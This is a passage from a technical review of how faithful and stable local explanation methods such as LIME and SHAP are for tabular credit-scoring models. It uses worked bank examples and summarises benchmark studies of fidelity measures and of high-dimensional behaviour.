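|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.12 | −0.08 |

In the marginal version, fixing her housing changes nothing, because the model doesn't use housing. In the conditional version, fixing it lowers the expected score from 0.60 to 0.44, since 90% of renters have low incomes. If housing comes first in the order, housing gets −0.16 and income gets the remaining −0.04. If income comes first, income gets the whole −0.20. The conditional row averages the two orders.

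The marginal value of zero is correct if the applicant wants to know whether the model would score her differently as a homeowner with the same income. An auditor might instead ask what someone could infer about her score from the fact that she rents, and the conditional value reflects that. A reader who confuses the two may accuse the bank of penalising renters. Similarly, ProPublica's formula for COMPAS could not show whether the model used race.

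The marginal version runs the model on impossible records, such as the renters with mortgages in the earlier example, where its output may be arbitrary. The conditional version avoids these records, but the analyst has to estimate how features vary together, which is hard because very few records match an applicant on many features at once. Lundberg and Lee define the values conditionally, but KernelSHAP usually gives marginal values because they assume that features are independent.

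### Measuring the error where it matters

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, separates the inputs used to fit a surrogate from those used to score it. If *g* is the surrogate and *f* the target model, the error is

*D*(*g*) = average of (*g*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))²,

where *X* comes from the evaluation distribution. If events really happened with the probabilities that *f* gives, *D* would be the average extra penalty for forecasting with *g* instead, under a standard rule called the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Target-Model Skill compares this error with that of a reference predictor *r*:

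skill = 1 − *D*(*g*) / *D*(*r*).

A perfect copy of the model has a skill of 1. A surrogate exactly as good as the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill.

In the first experiment, Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 cases where it gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each case, Burger drew 3,000 altered inputs from a normal distribution around the case with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a logistic surrogate (a linear formula converted to a probability) to them, and scored the surrogate on 4,500 others. The reference always predicted the network's average probability over the fitting inputs.

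| Distance from the case | Share of scoring inputs | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate's error was about twice as large near the case as overall. The overall error doesn't show this because it weights each of the three regions by its share of the inputs, and the nearest region contributes less than a tenth of the total. At the cases themselves, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. The results barely changed when Burger fitted the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions.

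All 50 cases were on the decision boundary, where a simple surrogate would be expected to fit poorly, so the figures don't show how large the error is for a typical case. Burger also used only one width, and the crescents have a radius of 1, so the altered inputs covered most of the data. A narrower neighbourhood might have given a much better fit near the case. The experiment does show that a surrogate can have a respectable overall score of 0.742 and still score poorly near the case it is supposed to explain.

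### Impossible records and changing reasons

Burger's second experiment measured how often the altered inputs contained unusual combinations of values. For radius and perimeter, two measurements of breast tumours that are almost perfectly correlated, independent sampling produced unusual combinations 66% of the time, compared with 12% for a sampler that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both rates were about 7%. Independent sampling is therefore a serious problem only for some pairs of features.

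Noise that preserves the correlations between features can still produce impossible values. Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of American census records, including capital gains and losses. Independent noise produced an impossible record 72.9% of the time, and correlation-preserving noise 73.2%. Most people in these records have zero gains and zero losses. Noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one becomes negative in about three draws out of four. Copying whole records from the 150 nearest real people produced no impossible values.

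In another test, which used six different features, LIME's own sampler broke physical limits in 0.2% of draws. Four of those features were categories such as occupation, and the test left out capital gains and losses. The difference between 73% and 0.2% comes mostly from the choice of features, so it is not evidence that LIME's sampler is safer. Nearly all of the sampler's records also contained fractional values, such as an age of 41.7, which are harmless in themselves.

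The third experiment tested whether the sampling method changes the explanation. Burger trained random forests on the six features and explained 250 predictions. Burger fitted each surrogate to 1,500 altered inputs, using LIME's weights and fitting procedure without bands. In the reference version, the inputs were whole records copied from the 150 nearest people in the training data. Other versions shuffled some or all of the columns, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. Burger scored every surrogate on the 50 nearest people whose records were not used to fit either the forest or the surrogate.

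| Altered inputs | Top feature differs from reference | Squared disagreement | Error at the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nearby records (reference) | – | 0.0064 | 0.043 |
| Whole nearby records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 0.044 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 | 0.034 |
| Category columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 0.089 |

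Shuffling every column changed the main reason for one person in five but barely changed how well the surrogate matched the forest. Some of these changes are due to chance, because drawing the records again changed the main reason for 8% of people. A low error doesn't single out one explanation, because two formulas can give nearly the same predictions for nearby people while weighting the features differently, like the earlier additive models that could use either time in the job or time at the address.

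Burger warns against judging LIME as a method by its poor result in the last row. LIME's sampler draws from the whole training population, not from nearby people. It also spreads its values more widely, can produce values outside the real range, and ignores links between features. The experiment changes all of these at once. The inputs used for scoring are also nearby real people, so they resemble the records in the other five versions. A test on hypothetical changes to one person's record might have ranked the samplers differently.

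Still, the table shows that breaking the links between features among nearby people hardly raised the error, so the wide spread or distant centre of LIME's sample may matter more. This evidence is weak, because shuffling the columns of people who are already similar seldom produces strange combinations. A detector flagged 4.8% of the fully shuffled records as unusual, against 35.9% of LIME's.

### Closer samples and more flexible surrogates

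If the altered inputs are in the wrong place, the obvious fix is to draw them around the case. LEMON does this by picking a random direction from the case and then a random distance that follows the analyst's chosen weighting, so no samples are wasted far away. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with LIME on five tabular datasets, with three kinds of target model and six widths, and found that it reduced the typical error (the square root of the average squared disagreement) by 47% on average.

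Their own method, HF-LIME, keeps this sampling and replaces the straight line with a sum of hinges. A hinge is a function such as max(0, 15 − savings), which is zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other. HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. These are the errors at LIME's default width on a credit dataset with 15 features:

| Target model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
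|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Neural network | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

For the neural network, nearly all the improvement came from moving the samples, and the hinges added little. LIME's line, with an error of 0.650, was less accurate on these inputs than a constant prediction of 0.5, which explains nothing but can never be off by more than 0.5 when the target is a probability.

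The test favours the newer methods, because Shrestha and colleagues scored all three on the kind of samples that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model behaves around the case. But these samples ignore correlations and physical limits, so the scores don't show how well the surrogates match the model for real people near the case.

HF-LIME's explanations are also somewhat less readable. Shrestha and colleagues say that hinges are about as interpretable as a linear formula, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it on readers. To get one number per feature, they add up the coefficients of that feature's hinges. At the bank that ignores savings above $15,000, the savings part of the score can be written exactly as a constant minus 0.01 × max(0, 15 − savings). The only coefficient is −0.01, so their rule gives savings a negative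 attribution, although saving more raises our applicant's score. She would need to see the hinge itself, or a plot of it, to benefit from the better fit.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a tree as the surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered inputs, then soften its yes-or-no tests into gradual transitions and adjust the whole tree to match the target model more closely. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the target model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. With a neural network as the target model, the softened tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets. On California house prices, R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960. But a more flexible surrogate isn't always more faithful. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, R² fell from 0.865 to 0.713.

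The softened trees take more computation, and their explanations varied more between runs on most of the datasets. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute this variation to the trees' ability to pick up subtle patterns in each sample. They say that a reader can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but because the tests are gradual, several leaves contribute to each prediction, and a single path no longer reproduces the surrogate's output.

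On the California data, an ordinary tree with sharp tests reached 0.890, so most of the gain came from dropping the straight line. On the Ames data, the ordinary tree scored only 0.506, far below the line. Querying the target model usually takes little compute, so an analyst can fit both a line and a small tree to the same neighbourhood and compare them with the model on fresh inputs close to the case. A softened tree is needed only if neither is good enough.

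## How fidelity is measured and what the scores miss

The most direct way to measure fidelity is to compare a surrogate's outputs with those of its target model on fresh inputs. But many explanations are lists of attributions with no formula to compare, so researchers have devised other measures. The same explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Surrogate error and R²

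R² puts a surrogate's average squared disagreement with the target model on a common scale:

R² = 1 − Σ (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² / Σ (*f*(*z*) − *m*)².

As before, *f* is the target model and *g* the surrogate. The sums run over altered inputs *z*, and *m* is the target model's average output on those inputs. R² is Burger's skill score with *m* as the reference prediction. Computing R² requires only queries to the target model.

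An explanation should be scored on inputs that were not used to fit it. A linear formula with 19 features and a constant has 20 adjustable numbers, so it can usually match any model's outputs exactly on 20 altered inputs. Its R² on those inputs is then 1, even if it is useless on new ones.

R² also depends on how much the model's output varies. Suppose a surrogate is typically off by 0.01. Its R² is 0.99 if the model's scores in the neighbourhood have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.36 if they have a standard deviation of 0.0125. A good surrogate may therefore have a low R² where the model is nearly flat, so it helps to report the error in the model's own units as well.

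Both numbers are averages, so they can hide a poor fit at the case being explained, as they did in Burger's experiment with the two crescents. They also don't measure whether the surrogate's weights are right, because formulas that weight the features differently can give nearly the same predictions.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for attributions, which tests whether they predict how the output changes when the input changes:

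infidelity = average of ( φ·*I* − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) )².

*I* is the change subtracted from the case *x* to give the altered input *x* − *I*, and φ·*I* is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature. The attributions here are rates, such as 0.01 per thousand dollars. Lower infidelity is better. Rearranging the terms shows that infidelity is the squared error of a linear surrogate that must match the model's output at *x*.

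The infidelity score depends on which changes the analyst tries. The bank adds 0.01 to the applicant's score for each thousand dollars of savings, up to $15,000. Our applicant has $4,000, and the analyst tries raising her balance to $10,000 and to $30,000. Her score rises by 0.06 and 0.11. An attribution of 0.01 per thousand predicts rises of 0.06 and 0.26, so its infidelity is 0.011. An attribution of 0.005 per thousand predicts 0.03 and 0.13, so its infidelity is only 0.0007. The second attribution scores better even though it gives only half the actual effect of her next thousand dollars.

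Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the analyst changes the features. It is the gradient if the analyst makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, and occlusion if the analyst sets one feature at a time to zero. If the analyst switches off sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights, it is the Shapley values (after multiplying each rate by the feature's value). This fits Han and colleagues' life-expectancy test, in which the best method changed with the way they altered the features.

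*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses a variant of infidelity that first multiplies all the attributions by the single factor that fits best. This lets researchers compare methods that report on different scales. However, the score doesn't penalize attributions that are ten times too large, or attributions with every sign reversed, since the best factor can be negative. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of unit tests for explanation methods, infidelity usually gives only a rough idea of how a method compares with others, because nobody knows the true attributions.

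### Why an exact sum proves little

SHAP's attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average. The individual attributions can still be wrong, because the sum is only one equation and an explanation with ten features has ten numbers.

In the simple bank, the applicant has 10 thousand less in income and 8 thousand less in savings than average, and scores 0.13 less. These explanations all account for the whole difference:

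| Income, per thousand | Savings, per thousand | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (true) | 0.01 (true) | −0.05 − 0.08 = −0.13 |
| 0.013 | 0 | −0.13 + 0 = −0.13 |
| −0.003 | 0.02 | +0.03 − 0.16 = −0.13 |

According to the last row, earning more lowers her score. Yeh and colleagues show that if the analyst tests infidelity with only one change, from the case to a fixed reference, an explanation gets a perfect score exactly when its sum is right. All three rows then have an infidelity of zero.

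Sarpong and Commey note that methods whose attributions always sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline pass a test of that sum "trivially". KernelSHAP's software imposes the total before it estimates the individual attributions, so the total would be right even if the software had sampled far too few coalitions and the attributions were mostly noise. The exact sum guarantees that the attributions account for the whole difference, but it is not evidence that they credit the right features.

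### Deleting and restoring features

If an explanation names the features that matter, deleting them should change the prediction. In a deletion test, the analyst removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and notes the model's score after each step. A fast fall counts in the explanation's favour. An insertion test starts from an empty record and restores the features in the same order, so a fast rise is good. Analysts usually summarise both tests by the area under the score curve, which is roughly the average score across the steps.

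Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give two related measures for an explanation that simply names a set of features *R*:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only *R*).

High comprehensiveness is good, since the model needed the named features. Low sufficiency is good, since they were enough by themselves.

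These tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a bank scores applicants by giving 0.4 for owning a home and another 0.5 for having both sufficient income and a guarantor. An applicant who meets all three conditions scores 0.9.

| Ranking | Scores as features go | Scores as features return |
|---|---|---|
| Home, income, guarantor | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Income, home, guarantor | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.9 |

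Suppose a model adds 0.4 to an applicant's score for owning a home and 0.5 for having both an income and a guarantor, and she has all three. Ranking income first does better on the deletion test, because removing her income lowers the score by 0.5, while removing her home lowers it by only 0.4. Ranking the home first does better on the insertion test, because income adds nothing without a guarantor. The Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has none of the three, are 0.4 for the home and 0.25 each for the income and the guarantor. SHAP would therefore rank the home first and do worse on the deletion test, even though its values are correct.

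Like SHAP, these tests have to replace the features they remove, and filling in the average age for a retired applicant may produce a 40-year-old with a pension. If the score then drops sharply, the model may rely on age, or it may behave erratically on a record unlike any in its training data. The tests can also miss an important feature, because changing one doesn't always change the output, as Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. The guarantor and the collateral in the loan with two ways to qualify are examples.

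ROAR ("remove and retrain") is meant to avoid the unfamiliar records. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the analyst masks the highest-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after masking features at random. Because the new model is trained on masked records, they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but it may rely on different features than the original model did. If two features carry nearly the same information, the new model can use the one that remains, and accuracy will hardly fall even if the original relied entirely on the one that was removed. ROAR can also fail to distinguish between attribution methods. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for tabular data, the methods compared scored within about 1.7% of one another on ROAR, although the new method did better than the others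 on a test of individual explanations.

### Testing explainers on models with known contributions

None of the measures so far checks an attribution against the right answer. That is possible if the target model is itself a sum, because each term's contribution can be read off. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built the most detailed test of this kind. They generated 2,000 synthetic models, varying the number of features, the number and size of the interactions, and how many features the model ignored. They also trained additive models and additive neural networks on real data. In one of their examples the formula is

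*F*(*x*) = *x*₁ + *e*^*x*₄ + log(*x*₁*x*₄) + *x*₄/*x*₁,

with two further features that do nothing.

The true contributions can't always be compared one to one with the explanation's, because a model may have a term for two features together while LIME and SHAP give one number per feature. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching procedure, MatchEffects, links each model term to every explanation term that shares a feature with it. Terms connected directly or through others form a group, and the procedure compares the group totals. The additive bank model described earlier gave our applicant −0.20 for income, −0.70 for savings and −0.10 for the two combined. These three terms form one group with a total of −1.00, and her age forms another. An explanation that gives −0.25 to income and −0.75 to savings matches the total exactly, as does one that gives −0.90 to income and −0.10 to savings. The test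 therefore does not penalize an explainer for dividing credit wrongly within a group.

The researchers also had to convert the explanations to a common meaning. LIME and a similar method, MAPLE, return coefficients, which they multiplied by the feature's value. SHAP measures each contribution from its average, so they added the average back. They then calculated the cosine distance between the true contributions *a* and the explained ones *b*:

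distance = 1 − (*a*·*b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖).

It is 0 if the two lists are in the same proportions, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. The averages on real data for two of the explainers were:

| Data | Target model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS re-arrest | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS re-arrest | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
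| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

On the FICO GAM, LIME's attributions were almost unrelated to the features' real contributions. On the synthetic models, every explainer's errors grew with more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. LIME failed to produce any explanation for many of the larger models, and the models it did explain were simpler, which is the only reason its curve appears to improve with more features.

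SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because exact Shapley values of the summed score would get a distance of zero on every model in the test. Features in different groups don't interact, so the exact Shapley values of a group must add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and the researchers add that average back. The results show that the software approximates Shapley values well on these models, but not that Shapley values are the right summary of a model with strong interactions, where the hard question is how to divide a group's total among its features.

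LIME's results depend partly on how the test defines a correct explanation. At the bank that stops counting savings at $15,000, an applicant with $30,000 has savings that add 0.15 to her score, but another $1,000 would add nothing. A good local line therefore has a slope of zero there. Multiplying that slope by her balance gives zero, which the test counts as an error of 0.15. So LIME may have described some of these models' slopes correctly and still scored badly. But a reader who takes LIME's weights as shares of the score, as many people do, would be badly misled about the FICO model.

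SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates how features vary together, did worse than plain SHAP on the Boston GAM (0.111 against 0.001, where lower is better), which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. Conditional methods like SHAPR give credit to features that the model ignores but that are informative about the ones it uses. In the earlier example, renting received −0.08 even though the model ignores housing. Any test based on the model's own sum will count that credit as a mistake.

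An explainer's contributions add up to a prediction of the model's output, so the experiment also checked whether explainers with more accurate predictions had more correct attributions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.8 on the FICO neural network and 0.2 on the FICO GAM. These figures are very rough because only four explainers were ranked, but they still support the researchers' conclusion that a surrogate with accurate predictions doesn't necessarily have faithful attributions.

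### A different truth and a different winner

Rahnama and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 datasets, using logistic regression and naive Bayes models, whose log-odds are sums of feature contributions. LIME came closer than SHAP to the true contributions on both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. On rank correlation, which considers only the order of the features, the best method was a simpler one that shuffles one feature's values and averages the change in the output. In some cases LIME's and SHAP's rankings were negatively correlated with the true ranking.

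Part of the conflict with Carmichael and Scheirer may come from different definitions of a feature's true contribution. For logistic regression, Rahnama and colleagues define it as the feature's coefficient times its value, without subtracting the average contribution. In the simple bank, that makes the true contributions 0.25 for income and 0.04 for savings, whereas the exact SHAP values, which do subtract the average, are −0.05 and −0.08. The cosine distance between the two lists is 1.66, where 2 would mean exactly opposite directions. Adding back the average contributions of 0.30 and 0.12 reduces the distance to zero, so the correct SHAP values score badly here only because they use a different baseline.

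More recent benchmarks use the same idea. *AGOP-IxG* generates synthetic tabular data of three kinds (linear, nonlinear with few relevant features, and interacting), so that every record has known attributions. It scores explainers on rank correlation, on whether they find the most important features, and on how much credit they give to pure-noise features. Since the same paper proposes the winning method, an independent comparison would be useful. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that whenever only the rule behind synthetic data is known, the trained model may have learned something else, so an explanation that matches the rule may be wrong about the model.

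Known-answer tests also need models that people can already understand. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that fails on these models should not be expected to succeed on a typical neural network, which has more interactions. That is reasonable, but passing the test is weaker evidence that an explainer will succeed on such a network.

### Do the measures agree?

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the measures infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They then rewrite eight measures, which fall into three families, in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the input being explained, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results.

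| Family | What a good explanation does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; correlation between attributions and score changes |
| Dependence | Altering the features it names moves the score | Comprehensiveness; deletion curves |
| Retained support | The features it names keep the score high, or altering the others changes little | Sufficiency; insertion curves |

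On this account, "income" and "home" in the earlier example are good answers to different questions about the same applicant, so the disagreement isn't measurement error and more queries won't remove it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by how people will use the explanation.

American lenders must send refused applicants a notice listing the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but add nothing separately. A late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors get Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full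 4. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rate this notice differently. Keeping only the late payment and the inquiries retains 5.5 of the total 9.5, more than any other pair, so the notice has the best possible sufficiency score. Deleting them removes 5.5, but deleting the late payment and the credit use would remove 7, so that pair scores higher on comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is closer to what an applicant needs when she is looking for mistakes in her file. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer it as a general rule, because it can give no credit to either of two factors when each alone would be enough for a penalty.

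Studies have found different amounts of disagreement between measures in practice. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found that on relational databases, methods that ranked the columns similarly mostly had similar fidelity scores. But in one case, a Shapley method and a method that learns which columns to mask ranked the columns differently and had almost the same fidelity scores, so a user could not have chosen between them on fidelity. Disagreement was much greater in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), which concerns explanations written by language models. Averaged over four models, two yes-or-no tests of faithfulness gave opposite verdicts on 48% of the answers to a set of commonsense questions, about as often as two coin tosses would disagree. This figure shouldn't be applied to loan models, because written explanations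 are a different problem from tabular attributions.

One way to choose among measures is to test the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the diagnosticity of a measure *F* as

*D*(*F*) = P( *F* ranks *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v* ).

Testing a fidelity measure requires pairs of explanations where someone already knows which is more faithful, and such pairs are hard to find. According to Shanklin and colleagues, one study compared faithful explanations with random ones. A useful measure must be able to distinguish those, but it may still fail to show whether a LIME or a SHAP explanation is more faithful.

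### Stable and wrong, faithful and unstable

It is tempting to use stability as a substitute for fidelity, since it is much easier to check. Yeh and colleagues measure its opposite, the largest change in the explanation Φ when the case moves by at most *r*:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x*)‖ over all *y* within *r* of *x*.

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect sensitivity score of zero, but Yeh and colleagues point out that it is also vacuous. A correct explanation can also be highly sensitive. The bank stops counting savings at $15,000, so the exact slope is 0.01 for an applicant with $14,990 and zero for one with $15,010. Both explanations are right, but they differ completely even though the applicants' scores are practically the same. Yeh and colleagues also found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs reduced its sensitivity and, in most cases, its infidelity.

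In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how SHAP's explanation of a single case can change when the procedure is repeated. They use "explanation multiplicity" for substantially different explanations of the same case from repeated runs of one procedure. In their opening example, a neural network trained on the German credit data rejects an applicant with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run, with the same model and applicant, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

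They tested five kinds of model on four tabular datasets. Each run drew 100 background records, a common choice in SHAP's own tutorials, and they compared five runs for every case. One way to compare two runs is the ordinary distance between the lists of attributions. Another considers only the sets *A* and *B* of top three features:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (features in both *A* and *B*) / (features in either).

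Artificial explanations with random variation set the threshold for a large distance. Practically no pair of runs exceeded it when measured by ordinary distance. When measured by the top three features, 24% to 49% of pairs exceeded it for one of the neural networks, depending on the dataset. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where the gap was largest, even the single most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. Features with similar attributions can swap ranks after tiny changes, so someone who receives only the ranked list of reasons sees a less stable part of the explanation than the attribution values. Even confident predictions sometimes had unstable lists.

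Two conflicting runs can both be faithful. The Give Me Some Credit dataset has ten features, and the researchers allowed up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every combination of features. Each run should therefore be close to exact for the 100 people it drew as a comparison group. The applicant gets different reasons because the bank compared her with different people each time.

K-means, which replaces the background records with a few typical profiles, made the runs agree much more closely. But on the same dataset, its attributions were roughly three to eight times as far from those based on the full training data as attributions from random samples were. For a decision tree, the top three features exceeded the yardstick in 89% of comparisons with the full-data result, against 6% for random samples. K-means attributions are repeatable, but they use a different comparison group, so they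 are wrong for anyone who thinks the group is all past applicants. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how the results vary. This takes more computation, and one run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

### One trust score or separate diagnostics

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose combining stability and fidelity in a single Trust Score:

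*T* = α*R* + β*F*, with α + β = 1.

*R* is high if the explanation hardly changes when they add a little noise to the input. *F* comes from a deletion test in which they replace the top *k* features with their averages:

*F* = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k*)| / |*f*(*x*)|,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and averaged over several values of *k*. They gave both parts equal weight and tried the score on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 83 features. A single number is convenient for an organisation that has to compare many models and explainers, and the weights make its priorities explicit.

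However, Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the fidelity term, *F*, backwards. They take a high *F* to mean that deleting the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when deleting them changes nothing. For their neural network, LIME's top three features had an *F* of 0.984, which they take as proof that the network uses those features. By the formula, deleting them changed the prediction by less than 2% on average, while deleting SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. The Trust Score still ranks LIME above SHAP, by 0.812 to 0.729. Replacing *F* with 1 − *F* puts SHAP ahead, by 0.47 to 0.43.

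The stability part is also flawed. For some predictions that a boosted-tree model made with near certainty, SHAP returned zero for every feature. To avoid an undefined result, the researchers added a tiny constant to each attribution before rescaling them to sum to 1, which turns an explanation of all zeros into one where every feature matters equally. If the explanation is all zeros again after noise is added, it counts as perfectly stable. The same model had an *F* of 0.620 for SHAP whether they deleted three features or 82, so the test could not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Ralinirina and colleagues noticed this and advise checking for overconfident models before auditing explanations. All three of their original models had near-perfect test results, but that did not make the explanations reliable. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular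 Data* likewise found, across 32 datasets, that models that performed better did not always have better explanations.

Ralinirina and colleagues concede that a single number loses nuance and that no choice of weights is right everywhere. Correcting the formula would not solve either problem. Rahnama and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness are separate properties, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures and any disagreement between them. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed fifteen surveys and found that fidelity was widely accepted as a criterion, but found no threshold for an acceptable score.

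With equal weights, an explanation with a stability of 1.0 and a fidelity of 0.4 has the same Trust Score as one with 0.7 on both. In the first case, the bank gives applicants the same poor explanation every time, and rerunning the explainer won't help. In the second, a larger sample might fix the problem.

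## How each approach copes with hundreds or thousands of features

Most of the examples so far have had ten features or fewer. A lender that buys credit bureau records may have hundreds, and one-hot encoding adds more. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, every explainer's errors grew with the number of features, which suggests that methods that work on small models may not work on models this large.

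### Why LIME's neighbourhood stops being local

Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's source code, gives an altered input at distance *D* from the case the weight

√exp(−*D*² / *w*²) = exp(−*D*² / (2*w*²)), with a default width *w* of 0.75√*d*,

where *d* is the number of features. Suppose the analyst turns off LIME's bands and explains a prediction for an exactly average applicant. After standardising, each altered value is a random draw from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *D*² is the sum of *d* such draws, each squared, so it averages *d* and has a standard deviation of √(2*d*). With ten features, *D*² usually falls between 5.5 and 14.5. With 1,000 features it usually falls between 955 and 1,045, so all the altered applicants are about equally far away.

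With the default width, the weight is exp(−*D*² / (1.125*d*)), which is typically about 0.41. If *D*² changes by one standard deviation, the exponent changes by √(2*d*) / (1.125*d*), or about 1.26/√*d*. In a linear approximation, the weights therefore vary by about 40% with ten features (the exact figure is 35%), 13% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. With the bands on, as they are by default, the weights vary less, by about 12% with ten features and 1.2% with 1,000.

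With weights this even, the fit is hardly local. By the earlier formula, the default width moves the centre of the weighted sample only 1/(1 + 0.5625*d*) of the way from the average to the case. For our applicant, who has $4,000 in savings against an average of $12,000, the centre is about $10,800 with ten features and $11,986 with 1,000.

At the bank that stops counting savings at $15,000, we can compare her with an applicant who has $30,000. If savings are normally distributed and the score is a sum of separate effects, LIME's surrogate gives these effects for another $10,000 in savings:

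| | Applicant with $4,000 | Applicant with $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 0.100 | 0 |
| LIME, 10 features | 0.072 | 0.052 |
| LIME, 100 features | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| LIME, 1,000 features | 0.065 | 0.064 |

With 1,000 features, the two applicants get almost the same explanation, although saving more would help one and do nothing for the other. The figure of 0.065 is a reasonable summary of how savings affect scores across all applicants, which makes it a global explanation even though it is presented as an explanation of one applicant's score.

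Garreau and von Luxburg derived what happens with the bands on. As the width grows, every altered input ends up with a weight of 1, and the coefficient of a feature with four bands approaches

4/3 × (average output when the feature is in the case's band − average output overall).

This formula uses nothing else about the applicant, so a retired homeowner and a student with similar savings get the same coefficient for savings, even if the model treats savings very differently for the two.

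*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) applies LIME to a real credit model, a set of boosted trees with 100 features. The trees predicted well, but LIME gave many features low weights and rated almost all of them as equally important. Visani and colleagues attribute this to LIME's distance weights. That may be only part of the reason, since a regression that weights all samples equally can still pick out a feature that dominates the model everywhere. The trees may in fact have relied on many similar credit variables, with no few dominating. The paper advises analysts to reduce the number of features before training the model. This is sensible, but a bank that can manage with 20 features has also removed one of the main obstacles to using a readable model.

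### Narrower widths and better samples

Narrowing the kernel width doesn't solve the problem. A width of one standard deviation would move the centre of the weighted inputs halfway to the case being explained, but with 100 features, hardly any altered inputs would be close enough to count. Even for an average applicant, LIME would need nearly two million draws, rather than its default 5,000, to get as much information as one equally weighted input would give.

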